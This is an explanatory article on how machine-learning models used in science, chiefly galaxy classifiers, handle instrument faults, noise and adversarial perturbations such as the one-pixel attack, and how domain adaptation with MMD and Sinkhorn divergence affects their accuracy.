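# Robustness of machine learning to corrupted scientific measurements

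## How scientific data get corrupted, and how this differs from an attack

Scientists use machine-learning models to sort galaxies by shape, to pick out earthquakes in ground-motion records, to reject uninteresting collisions at particle accelerators and to clean up telescope images. Such a model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. It tends to work well on data that resemble those examples, but instruments do not always deliver such data. Sensors fail, amplifiers add noise, stray particles leave tracks in images, and compression software discards detail.

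A corruption is a change to the data or the model's stored numbers that comes from the instrument, the environment or the processing, and that nobody aimed at the model. An adversarial attack is a change to an input that someone chose, usually by running a search, to make one particular model fail. *DeepAdversaries* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues, 2021), a study of galaxy classifiers, describes the best-known example, in which a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon, with very high confidence, after someone adds a computed pattern too faint for a person to notice. Some attacks use the model's weights and gradients, while others work without any inside information.

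The main difference between a fault and an attack is that a fault does not depend on the model that later processes the data. A cosmic ray, for example, strikes the same pixels whichever model processes the image. Researchers do sometimes use an attack as a stand-in for a natural fault. The difference matters when reading the literature because most work on robustness has concerned attacks, and a model can handle attacks well and faults badly, or the reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that many authors treated "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" as the same thing.

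### From sensor to model

When a star's light falls on a charge-coupled device (CCD), the silicon sensor in many large astronomical cameras, it frees electrons that each pixel collects during the exposure. Errors begin at this stage. Light arrives in discrete packets, so the count fluctuates even if the star is steady (shot noise). Heat also frees electrons, which adds a dark current. Charge already in a pixel pushes some later electrons into neighbouring pixels, so bright stars appear slightly wider than faint ones (the brighter-fatter effect). Defective pixels stay bright or dark regardless of the light that reaches them. A charged particle crossing the silicon leaves a spot or streak, known as a cosmic-ray hit.

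When the exposure ends, the camera shifts the charge pixel by pixel towards amplifiers at the edge of the sensor. A little charge stays behind at each shift and forms a trail behind the star's image. The amplifier converts charge to voltage and adds readout noise, the random error of the electronics. Each amplifier also has its own gain and offset, so even a uniformly lit sensor produces an image with jumps in brightness. At high charge the response stops being proportional to the light, and then it saturates. Signal can also leak from one amplifier's line into another's on the way to the readout board, which is called crosstalk. The digitiser then rounds the voltage to a whole number and loses differences smaller than one step.

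The data may then be compressed, either losslessly, which keeps every value, or lossily, which changes values, often within a stated error bound, to make the file smaller. During storage or transmission, a bit can flip or a block of data can go missing. The model is also held in memory, where a particle strike can change one of its weights, so it can give a wrong output even when every pixel of the input is correct.

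*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) documents a real chain of this kind for the commissioning camera of the Rubin Observatory in Chile. The camera's software applies sixteen corrections in a fixed order, undoing the chain roughly from the electronics back to the silicon. It starts with rounding in the digitiser, then moves to saturation, gain, crosstalk and non-linearity, and later to dark current, the brighter-fatter effect and defective pixels. According to *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026), which describes the code for Rubin's ten-year sky survey, these corrections come before all other processing of a raw exposure and depend on calibration data that are produced and verified separately.

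So a model downstream usually receives what remains of a fault after correction, plus any errors the correction introduced. *Mitigation of the Brighter-Fatter Effect in the LSST Camera* (2023) interpolated over bright pixels, dark pixels and cosmic-ray artifacts, but sensibly excluded those pixels when computing how pixel values vary together under even illumination. An interpolated value makes the image usable but is not a measurement, and a model that receives the image without a list of repaired pixels has no direct way to tell which values were measured.

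### Sorting the faults

The remedies for a fault depend on how long it lasts. A momentary fault, such as a cosmic-ray hit or a glitch (a short burst of noise in a time series), spoils one exposure or a few seconds of data, and a second exposure may fix the problem. A permanent fault, such as a dead channel, is predictable, so the operators can record it once and train a model with that channel missing. Drift is harder to handle because the training data go out of date without any visible failure. For example, an amplifier's gain may change with temperature, or a sensor may age under radiation.

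The location of the corruption matters as much. If operators know which pixels are bad, they can mask them, which means marking them so that later steps ignore them. Cosmic-ray hits have to be found before they can be masked, and the search will miss some and flag some real stars. Readout noise affects every value, so masking can't remove it.

| Fault | Where it enters | How long it lasts | Is its position known? |
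|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic-ray hit | Sensor | One exposure | Only after a search |
| Dead channel | Sensor or wiring | Usually permanent | Usually, once logged |
| Glitch | Sensor or surroundings | Often seconds or less | Only after a search |
| Readout noise | Amplifier | Always present | Affects every value |
| Gain drift | Amplifier | Slow change | Channel known, size uncertain |
| Crosstalk | Cables and electronics | Persistent | Predictable from the wiring |
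| Lossy compression | Compressor | Permanent once saved | Can affect every value |
| Flipped bit | Storage or model memory | Until someone rewrites it | Only with a check |

The damage also depends on whether the fault is in the training data, the inputs at the time of use, or the stored weights. If most training examples of one class of object came from a noisy detector, the model can learn to treat noise as evidence for that class. Steady noise in the inputs may do little harm if it was also present in training, but it can ruin the results if it was not. A fault in the stored weights can affect the output for every input until someone reloads the model.

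### Average case and worst case

Let f be a classifier, and let x be an input with correct label y, drawn from the clean data. Let c be a corruption, drawn from a distribution C that reflects how often each fault occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over that distribution:

corruption robustness = average over c ∼ C of P[ f(c(x)) = y ]

Adversarial robustness replaces the average by the worst case. For a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed a limit ε, it is

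adversarial robustness = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here the adversary picks a new δ for each input. Hendrycks and Dietterich's printed formula places the minimum outside the probability, which, taken literally, means the adversary picks the single δ that does the most harm across all inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the per-input version. It calls the set of all misclassified points the error set and counts how many clean inputs lie farther than ε from it.

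Corruption robustness is easier to measure than worst-case robustness. Researchers can estimate it by sampling corruptions and counting the model's mistakes. With 1,000 samples and a true error rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard for each test point, as Ford and colleagues note, so researchers search for errors and report the nearest one they find. If the search finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

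The average can hide a model's failure on a rare corruption. If a sensor drops out in 1% of exposures and the model gets every one of them wrong, corruption robustness falls by only about one percentage point, which a reader of the headline figure would never notice. The figure's accuracy also depends on how well C is known. Scientific users have an advantage here over almost everyone else, because an instrument's operators can often estimate C from logs of dead channels, dark exposures and calibration runs, whereas nobody really knows C for photographs on the internet.

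### A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions

An image of 100 × 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, here each between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and labels the image "merging galaxies" if the score exceeds a threshold. In this example, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, so the weight vector has length 1, the square root of 10,000 × 0.01². One image scores 0.5 above the threshold.

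An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.005 in the direction that lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, and together they lower it by 0.5. This brings the image to the threshold, so any further shift in the same direction flips the label. A shift of 0.005 is slightly more than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

If noise shifts every pixel by the same 0.005, but up or down at random, the change has the same length as before. Its contributions mostly cancel, because 10,000 random signs typically add up to around 100 instead of 10,000, and the score moves by about 0.005. That is the worst case divided by 100, the square root of the number of dimensions. Random shifts would typically need to be 0.5 per pixel, half the full brightness range, to move the score by 0.5. Even the most harmful of a billion random draws would move the score only about six times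 as far as a typical one, while the attack moves it a hundred times as far.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, noise in a random direction must be √d times as long as the smallest label-changing perturbation to alter the label, with high probability and up to constant factors. If an adversary can search only within m randomly chosen directions, the factor is √(d/m). With 10,000 dimensions, random noise must therefore be about 100 times the worst-case length, while an adversary who can search 100 directions needs a change only about 10 times that length.

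Instrument faults can still be harmful, because many of them do not point in random directions. If every weight in the example were +0.01, the classifier would measure total brightness, and an amplifier offset that lowered every pixel by 0.005 would be exactly the attacker's change, even though nobody had searched for it. A single dead pixel could change this score by at most 0.01. It becomes dangerous when the model puts most of its weight on a few pixels, including the dead one.

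### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to read the worst case off the average one. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image. If the boundary between two classes is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that part is an ordinary bell curve of width σ however many dimensions there are. Suppose a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary. The distance from the clean image to the boundary is then

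d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations out on one side, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary about 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves lie much farther out, at about σ√n in n dimensions. For the 3,072 numbers in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, that is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. In 10,000 dimensions it is 10, or 43 times.

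The straight-line prediction assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have, so the paper tested it on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each test image, it measured the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error by following the model's gradient. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. On this account, the attack on the panda needs no exotic explanation, because a classifier that makes a few mistakes in noise should also make mistakes close to the original image.

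Part of the argument holds for any boundary. A theorem on Gaussian distributions shows that if noisy copies of an image have an error rate μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary makes the median distance to an error as large as possible for a given error rate. This result is relevant to instruments because their data already contain noise when they reach the model. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies and gives no such bound for the clean image at their centre.

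When the boundary of the error set is curved, the error rate in noise can be a poor guide to the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A narrow spike of the error set may reach close to the image but occupy so little volume that random noise almost never lands in it. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows network boundaries that are flat in some cross-sections, highly curved in others, and far from the image in most random ones. Ford and colleagues tested a panda photograph with noise at σ = 0.08, and 0.1% of the noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which for a flat boundary implies a distance of 0.246. Their search found that class at 0.189, fairly close to the estimate, but it also found a different wrong class, the indri (a lemur), at 0.024. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues covers curved boundaries only if, for one random direction in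 10,000 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature is at least 50,000 times its distance from the image. Their experiments on deep networks matched the estimates anyway, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary. There are exceptions, though, such as a handwritten-digit network examined by Ford and colleagues, whose adversarial training had improved its resistance to small changes but not its accuracy in noise.

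The link is even weaker for non-Gaussian faults. Ford and colleagues tested networks trained on either noisy or adversarial images. Both kinds of training helped against noise but made the networks much worse at handling fog and contrast changes. Under the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

Their result on compression should worry anyone who uses lossy compression to store data. Training on Gaussian noise raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five noise levels. They then tested the same classifiers on noisy images saved as JPEGs, a change that a person can hardly see. On these images, noise training raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest noise level, saving the images as JPEGs cut the noise-trained model's accuracy from 57% to 10%.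 This happened without an attacker, because the network had adjusted to one kind of noise and compression had turned it into a slightly different kind.

### ImageNet-C and its successors

The fog and contrast tests come from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to measure corruption robustness in a standard way. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet and altered them with 15 types of corruption in four groups:

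- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- weather and lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness)
- digital changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression)

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. The rules discourage training on any of them, since the purpose is to test how well a model handles faults absent from its training data.

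Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7.

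ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but it also made fewer on clean ones, 23.9% against 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore subtracted each model's clean error to measure only the loss that corruption causes. On this relative measure, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, networks had become more accurate in general but no more resistant to corruption. Larger networks did better on both measures, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a mean corruption error (mCE) of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1.

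Scores have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's report on a large vision model, gives an mCE of 19.6, the best in its comparison. The model's predecessor scored 24.1 and the closest rival 22.7. Some of this improvement may not be robustness in the original sense. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that models now train on huge collections of web images that already contain blur, noise and JPEG artifacts, so these corruptions are no longer new to them. Scores on ImageNet-C have begun to saturate. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions to be rare on the web. On these, accuracy was much lower on average and models differed far more, though the best models now match or beat the best human observers.

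Familiar edits can also change a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the embeddings of six large models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression. They found the models generally non-robust, and the edits also lowered accuracy on later tasks. This test seems closer to scientific use than a classification score, because an embedding can shift considerably before the predicted label changes, and that shift will already affect a distance or mass that an astronomer estimates from the embedding.

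The mCE formula is now used beyond ImageNet, but its scores can't be compared across benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies it to models that combine vision and language, with 49 corruption types and a different reference model for each of two question sets. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a network called VGG16-BN. Two of the models tested on it score 1.55 and 1.85, well above the reference value of 1, despite accuracies above 97% on clean characters. Even on ImageNet-C, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes, research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines, and the JPEG result above shows how much such a detail can matter.

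ImageNet-C is a poor guide to the corruptions found in scientific data. Shot noise, Gaussian noise, lossy compression and perhaps impulse noise, which Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute to bit errors, do carry over, but others, such as snow, do not occur inside a particle detector. The benchmark also omits instrument faults such as dead columns, crosstalk and amplifiers that drift for a month. It consists of colour photographs, while much scientific data consists of time series or lists of detector hits. It gives all 15 corruption types and all five severities equal weight, whereas in practice how often each occurs depends on the instrument. Its tests also rely on the right answer remaining unchanged and, in principle, recoverable after corruption. This holds for a photograph of a dog in fog, but enough noise can erase a faint galaxy altogether, in which case the correct output is "unknown".

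A later result suggests that the photographic suites underplay hardware faults. The newer collection ImageNet-3DCC includes bit errors, the corruption in it that most resembles a hardware failure. *Later Is Better* (2026), a paper on making vision models more efficient, reports scores for each corruption in the collection. At the highest severity, a small model called DeiT-S was 15.5% accurate on images with bit errors, compared with an average of 42.2% across all 12 corruptions.

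### Robustness and systematic uncertainty

Long before they used neural networks, physicists dealt with imperfect instruments by attaching two uncertainties to a measurement. The statistical uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and shrinks as more data arrive. The systematic uncertainty comes from inexact knowledge of the apparatus, the simulation or the analysis, and collecting more data of the same kind does not by itself reduce it. An unknown such as the detector's gain enters the analysis as a nuisance parameter, a quantity that is not of interest in itself but whose value affects the result.

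Suppose a classifier selects 1,000 events from a detector but would select 970 if the detector's gain were 2% lower. That sensitivity is a property of the model and a matter of robustness. If calibration determines the gain to within 2%, the experimenters assign a systematic uncertainty of about 30 events, alongside a statistical uncertainty of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). They could reduce the systematic uncertainty to about 8 events by calibrating the gain to within 0.5%, without changing the model. They could also reduce it by using a model that is less sensitive to gain. Neither change helps against a fault that nobody thought to include, and a wide error bar does not show that the model is robust.

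In *Bridging Machine Learning and Sciences*, Cheng (2022) describes how "robustness" changes meaning between fields. Machine-learning researchers often mean resistance to malicious inputs. Scientists searching for unusual signals, Cheng argues, want a model that works across many unseen signals, suffers little distortion when moved from simulated to real data, and ignores accidental correlations. The second requirement is hard to meet in practice because labelled training data in physics mostly come from simulators, and no simulator reproduces every fault of the real instrument. Cheng's description of scientific data as controlled and free of external noise because of laboratory conditions is hard to accept as a general statement, given the sixteen corrections on a telescope camera. There is better support for Cheng's point that scientists can often use control data to determine the size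 of the remaining error.

### Responses

Ćiprijanović and colleagues divide defences against attacks into reactive ones, which detect or clean a bad input after the model exists, and proactive ones, which strengthen the model beforehand. They consider the proactive group more relevant to science, since nobody is targeting the model. The same fact also speaks for the reactive group. An attacker who learns of a detector can design around it, and a cosmic ray cannot. In practice experiments draw on both:

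- Detect and discard: throw out the affected exposure, event or stretch of time, and accept the loss of data.
- Mask or inpaint: mark the bad values so that later steps ignore them, or replace them with estimates from their surroundings.
- Train on corrupted data: add simulated noise, gaps or dead channels to the training examples, which works best when the simulation resembles the real fault.
- Adapt: use domain adaptation, which trains the model to form similar internal representations of data from two conditions, even if one set has no labels.
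- Retrain: fit the model again on recent data once the instrument has changed.
- Harden the hardware: shield the electronics, use radiation-tolerant chips, or store error-correcting codes and spare copies.

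## Galaxy images: observing noise and single bad pixels

A sky survey's images improve over the years because astronomers keep adding exposures of the same patch of sky. A classifier trained on late, clean images may therefore fail on early, noisy ones. In *DeepAdversaries*, an early study of this problem, Ćiprijanović and colleagues measured how much accuracy a galaxy classifier loses to observing noise and tested whether a single bad pixel can change its output. They also tested whether domain adaptation helps in either case. The same group had already found that realistic noise made a simple classifier of merging galaxies useless.

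### One year and ten years of exposure

The 14,312 spirals, 8,151 ellipticals and 2,542 mergers came from IllustrisTNG100, a cosmological simulation of gas, stars, dark matter and black holes. The team labelled them automatically, using two statistics that describe how unevenly a galaxy's light is distributed. To balance the classes, they added flipped and rotated copies of the mergers, bringing that class to 12,710 images. They then split all the images at random into training (70%), validation (10%) and test (20%) sets. Because the copying came before the split, copies of the same merger could end up in both the training and test sets, which would make mergers look easier to recognise than they are.

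Each galaxy then had two noisy versions, one imitating a year of Rubin Observatory exposure and the other ten years. One year of exposure was 240 seconds in a green filter and 552 seconds in each of two redder ones. Ten times the exposure collects ten times the light, while the random noise grows only by a factor of √10, so the ten-year images had about 3.2 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the one-year images.

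The team trained ConvNet, a small network with three convolutional layers and about 1.2 million weights, and ResNet18, a standard design with about 11.2 million. Both reduce an image of 100 × 100 pixels in three colours to a latent vector of 256 numbers, which a final layer turns into a score for each of the three classes.

After ordinary training on ten-year images, ResNet18 correctly labelled 72% of the ten-year test images but only 43% of the one-year images. Answering "spiral" every time would have scored about 41%. Most of the mistakes were other galaxies labelled as mergers. In a sample of 250 galaxies, the network gave that label to 88% of the one-year images, perhaps because noise makes a smooth galaxy look somewhat lumpy, as colliding galaxies do.

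### Adaptation with maximum mean discrepancy

Domain adaptation here pulls the latent vectors of the two kinds of image together, so that a boundary learned on clean galaxies also works on noisy ones. The training procedure used the labels of the ten-year images and ignored those of the one-year images. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two sets of latent vectors are. Each training step works as follows:

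1. The network processes a batch of ten-year images and a batch of one-year images, which gives two clouds of points in a 256-dimensional space.
2. The program computes the usual classification loss from the ten-year images and their labels.
3. It computes the similarity of pairs of points, both within each cloud and between the two.
4. It combines the average similarities into the MMD, adds a multiple of this to the classification loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

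The similarity of two latent vectors a and b is usually a Gaussian kernel of width h:

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2h² )

It equals 1 when the two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write z and z′ for two independent draws from the clean cloud, and u and u′ for two from the noisy cloud. The standard formula is

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 E[k(z, u)]

where E is the average over draws. If the two clouds have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The total loss is

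L = L_class + λ L_MMD

and the team set λ to 0.05 after trying several values.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every clean image lands on one point and every noisy image on another, a distance r away. Then MMD² = 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2h²), where h is the kernel width. This is 0.79 when r = h and 1.98 when r = 3h. The maximum is 2, so at r = 3h the curve is almost flat and the gradient is too small to guide training well. A very wide kernel has the opposite weakness, because small differences barely change its value. Ćiprijanović and colleagues therefore combined several kernels of different widths.

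| Network | Training | Accuracy, ten-year images | Accuracy, one-year images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | With adaptation | 82% | 66% |
| ConvNet | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
| ConvNet | With adaptation | 69% | 57% |

With adaptation, ResNet18's accuracy on noisy images rose by 23 percentage points, but its accuracy on clean images also rose by 10, so not all of the gain is resistance to noise. According to the team, ordinary training overfitted to peculiarities of the training images, and the MMD term limited this and let training run for longer. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy, which shrank from 29 points to 16, is probably a fairer measure of how much adaptation helped with noise. ConvNet gives clearer evidence of resistance to noise. Its accuracy rose by 9 points on noisy images and fell by 1 on clean ones, so better classification overall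 can't explain the gain.

Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, was 0.001 in ordinary training and 0.0001 with adaptation, so the MMD term was not the only difference between them. The team also used a single random seed for all experiments, and later work with three seeds shows that networks differing only in their seed can differ by several points on unfamiliar data. The choice of seed very likely doesn't explain the 23-point gain and probably doesn't explain the 9-point gain, but a 1-point change is too small to interpret.

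The test also favoured MMD, because both sets contained the same galaxies in the same proportions. MMD aligns the overall distributions of features without regard to class. If the noisy survey had contained many more ellipticals, or a type of object missing from the clean one, the method could have pushed some galaxies towards the wrong class. Ćiprijanović and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against MMD for very complex problems.

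A comparison with plain data augmentation would also have been useful. The team had a simulator, the labels and an exact model of the noise, so they could have trained on labelled one-year images. Adaptation has a clearer advantage when nobody can simulate the difference between two instruments, or when the new data have no labels.

### The search for one harmful pixel

For the second fault, the team used the attack from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). The attack can change only one pixel, but by any amount. It finds the pixel by differential evolution, a search method that needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

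Each candidate solution consists of five numbers: two coordinates for the pixel and three colour values to put there. Su and colleagues start with 400 random candidates and create 400 new ones in each round. In the usual version of the method, each new candidate is an old one plus a fraction (here one half) of the difference between two others. The search applies each new candidate to the image, runs the classifier, and keeps either the new candidate or the old one it would replace, whichever raises the probability of the wrong class more. Because each new candidate is compared with only one old one, the population stays varied and the search is less likely to settle on a mediocre solution. The steps are large at first, when the candidates are scattered, and become smaller as the candidates gather around promising pixels. Su and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 runs of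 the classifier per image.

Ćiprijanović and colleagues allowed the search 80 rounds and attacked only 150 test images because computing time was limited. Even after adaptation, the attack changed the label ResNet18 gave to 136 of them. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy* (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), a shorter workshop version of the study, reports the same number for the network without adaptation. By this count adaptation gave no protection, although the team says the search needed more rounds against the adapted network. In one example, the ordinary network labelled the noisy image of a spiral galaxy a merger and the attacked image an elliptical. The adapted network classified the noisy image correctly but still labelled the attacked image an elliptical.

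The count of 136 is a little odd, because a network with 72% accuracy should label only about 108 of 150 randomly chosen images correctly before an attack. Either the sample contained mostly images that the network had classified correctly, or the count includes galaxies that it had already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) avoids this problem by counting an attack as a success only if the classifier was right beforehand. The choice of images can greatly affect the success rate. Su and colleagues attacked a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, bad pixels and other damage, including images that the classifiers already had wrong. The attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of these images, depending on the network, but on only 23% to 35% of the correctly classified original photographs.

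### Does an optimised pixel stand in for a faulty one?

The workshop paper gives the fullest reasons for using the one-pixel attack as a proxy. Software that compresses and decompresses large volumes of data could accidentally change a pixel, as could a fault in the CCD or its readout, a cosmic ray, or some other passing disturbance. The paper calls the attack the worst case of such errors.

This is a reasonable claim about worst cases, but it is little evidence of how often a real fault does harm. A fault could strike any of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 × 100 image. If exactly one of those pixels could flip the label, a perfect search would always find it, while a fault at a random position would flip the label at most once in 10,000 tries. If 1,000 pixels could flip the label, the search would succeed just as often, but a random fault could do harm up to one time in ten. The figure of 136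 out of 150 is compatible with either case.

Su and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of a random bad pixel when they compared their optimised search with random changes. For each image, they tried 100 random single-pixel changes and kept the most damaging result. On the damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, this changed the classification of 50% of images for one network, 42% for a second and 16% for a third, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for the optimised search. The three networks were about equally vulnerable to the search, but the third was far more resistant to random changes. Even the random-change figures overstate the fault rate, because they reflect the worst of 100 attempts per image. A direct test would make one random change per image and count the failures, much as physicists have done by masking random pixels of a collider sensor.

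The attack also differs from each of the faults that it represents:

- Dead pixels stay in the same, usually known, places, whereas the attack chooses the most harmful position afresh for every galaxy.
- A cosmic-ray hit adds charge to one exposure in one filter, often across several pixels, whereas the attack sets all three colours of one pixel at will. In the redder filters, the simulated ten-year exposure equals about 184 exposures of 30 seconds. Averaging alone would dilute a hit by that factor, even if the software for removing such hits had missed it.
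- Lossy compression usually changes many pixels by a small amount. The attack changes one pixel without any limit on size, which is nearly the reverse.

Before training, the team clipped pixel values at the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles. This would leave a single hot pixel in a real image no brighter than the galaxy's brightest pixels. The attack most likely changed the image after clipping, so its altered pixel, also unlike a real hot pixel in this respect, was not limited to that range.

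The 91% success rate did not carry over to real galaxies either. In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran a one-pixel attack on 3,542 real images in ten classes, with 400 candidates and 200 rounds for each image. The attack changed the predicted class of 3.6% of the images for an ordinary network, and 1.75% for the most resistant of the networks they had designed around rotation and reflection symmetries. The two studies differ in their images, classes and networks, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but its size suggests that the 91% figure reflects a particular classifier and its data more than galaxy images in general.

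In *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*, Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied two small networks, one for compressing particle-detector data and one for reading camera images of a fusion plasma. They left out adversarial attacks, arguing that scientific models run in controlled environments where nobody attacks them. Instead, they added random noise or set randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum value. The second test imitates dead and hot pixels much better than an optimised attack does.

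Their stated reason misses the point, however, because Ćiprijanović and colleagues used the attack to look for weaknesses and never supposed that anyone was attacking a telescope. Baldi and colleagues do much the same with errors in a network's stored weights, ranking the bits by estimated sensitivity and flipping the most sensitive ones first to simulate the worst case. The real disagreement is over when a worst case is informative. It is most useful when a single failure would be serious, as in the control of a machine. A galaxy catalogue is still useful with some wrong labels, so the error rate matters more than the worst case.

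Pandya and colleagues expect the Rubin survey to cover more than 20 billion galaxies. If one image in 1,000 reached the classifier with an unrepaired bad pixel, and one in 100 of those pixels flipped the label, bad pixels would cause about 200,000 wrong labels. Both rates are invented, and the first is probably too high. A classifier with 82% accuracy would mislabel 3.6 billion of the same galaxies even without bad pixels. Single bad pixels could still matter in a search for rare objects, where 200,000 false candidates might far outnumber a few thousand real ones, but for a general catalogue the noise level deserves far more attention.

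### Distances inside two networks

Adaptation did not reduce the number of flipped images, so the evidence that it protects against bad pixels comes mainly from latent distances. For each of the 136 galaxies, the team measured the distance between the latent vectors of the original and attacked images. The median distance rose from 16.0 with ordinary training to 35.8 with adaptation in ResNet18, and from 2.8 to 3.6 in ConvNet. The team concluded that the regions of the wrong classes had moved farther away, which would make an accidental flip less likely.

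Latent distances have no fixed unit. In any trained network of this kind, doubling every number in the latent vectors and halving the weights of the final layer would double all the distances but leave every prediction and every weakness unchanged. Ćiprijanović and colleagues decline to compare distances between ConvNet and ResNet18 because the two latent spaces differ. The same objection applies to two separately trained copies of ResNet18. The difference in weight decay makes the problem worse, because a weaker penalty allows larger weights, which can stretch the latent space.

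The results show some sign of such stretching. The median distance between the ten-year and one-year images of the same galaxy also grew, from 18.1 to 26.4, although adaptation was meant to bring the two sets together. The team attributes this to the noisy images, which had crowded into one region before adaptation and spread out over all three classes afterwards. That may well be right, but if the growth instead reflects a general change of scale, dividing it out reduces the increase for attacked images from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.5. For ConvNet, the same correction leaves a factor of about 1.2.

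The distance also depends on where the search stops. Differential evolution looks for a pixel that raises the probability of the wrong class, not for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, so an attacked image may lie well beyond the boundary. In their 2023 study, Pandya and colleagues did not find the expected link between distance and resistance. The network with the lowest flip rate had a shorter average latent distance than the ordinary network. Another network resisted the attack slightly better than the ordinary one, but its average distance was twice as long. The smallest change in a pixel's brightness that flips the label would be a better measure, because brightness has the same unit for every network.

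### Adaptation after DeepAdversaries

Later studies have mostly dropped the pixel attack and kept the adaptation. *SIDDA* (Pandya, Patel and colleagues, again including Ćiprijanović, 2025) replaces MMD with the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on the least total effort needed to move one cloud of latent vectors onto the other. A smoothing term makes the calculation fast, and with very strong smoothing the divergence behaves like MMD. The method adjusts the smoothing during training and learns how to balance alignment against classification, so users have fewer settings to tune by hand.

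They tested an ordinary convolutional network and a symmetric one, which is designed to account for 90-degree rotations and reflections. They ran every experiment with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on the unlabelled data, with the spread across seeds.

| Labelled data → unlabelled data | Network | Without adaptation | With SIDDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies: older survey → newer surveys | Ordinary | 70.7 ± 2.3% | 77.5 ± 0.6% |
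| Galaxies: older survey → newer surveys | Symmetric | 79.5 ± 1.5% | 83.1 ± 0.5% |
| Digits: clean → noisy | Ordinary | 68.3 ± 2.7% | 76.2 ± 1.1% |
| Digits: clean → noisy | Symmetric | 70.3 ± 1.0% | 87.6 ± 0.2% |
| Landscapes: optical → radar | Ordinary | 31.3 ± 3.8% | 36.8 ± 1.6% |
| Landscapes: optical → radar | Symmetric | 45.3 ± 4.3% | 48.1 ± 1.6% |

The galaxy rows are the most relevant here because they involve real images from different telescopes. Adaptation added 7 points for the ordinary network and 4 for the symmetric one, much less than the 23 points in *DeepAdversaries*. Switching to the symmetric network without adaptation added 9 points, more than adapting the ordinary network did. Adaptation hardly changed the ordinary network's accuracy on the labelled survey, so general improvement does not explain its 7-point gain this time.

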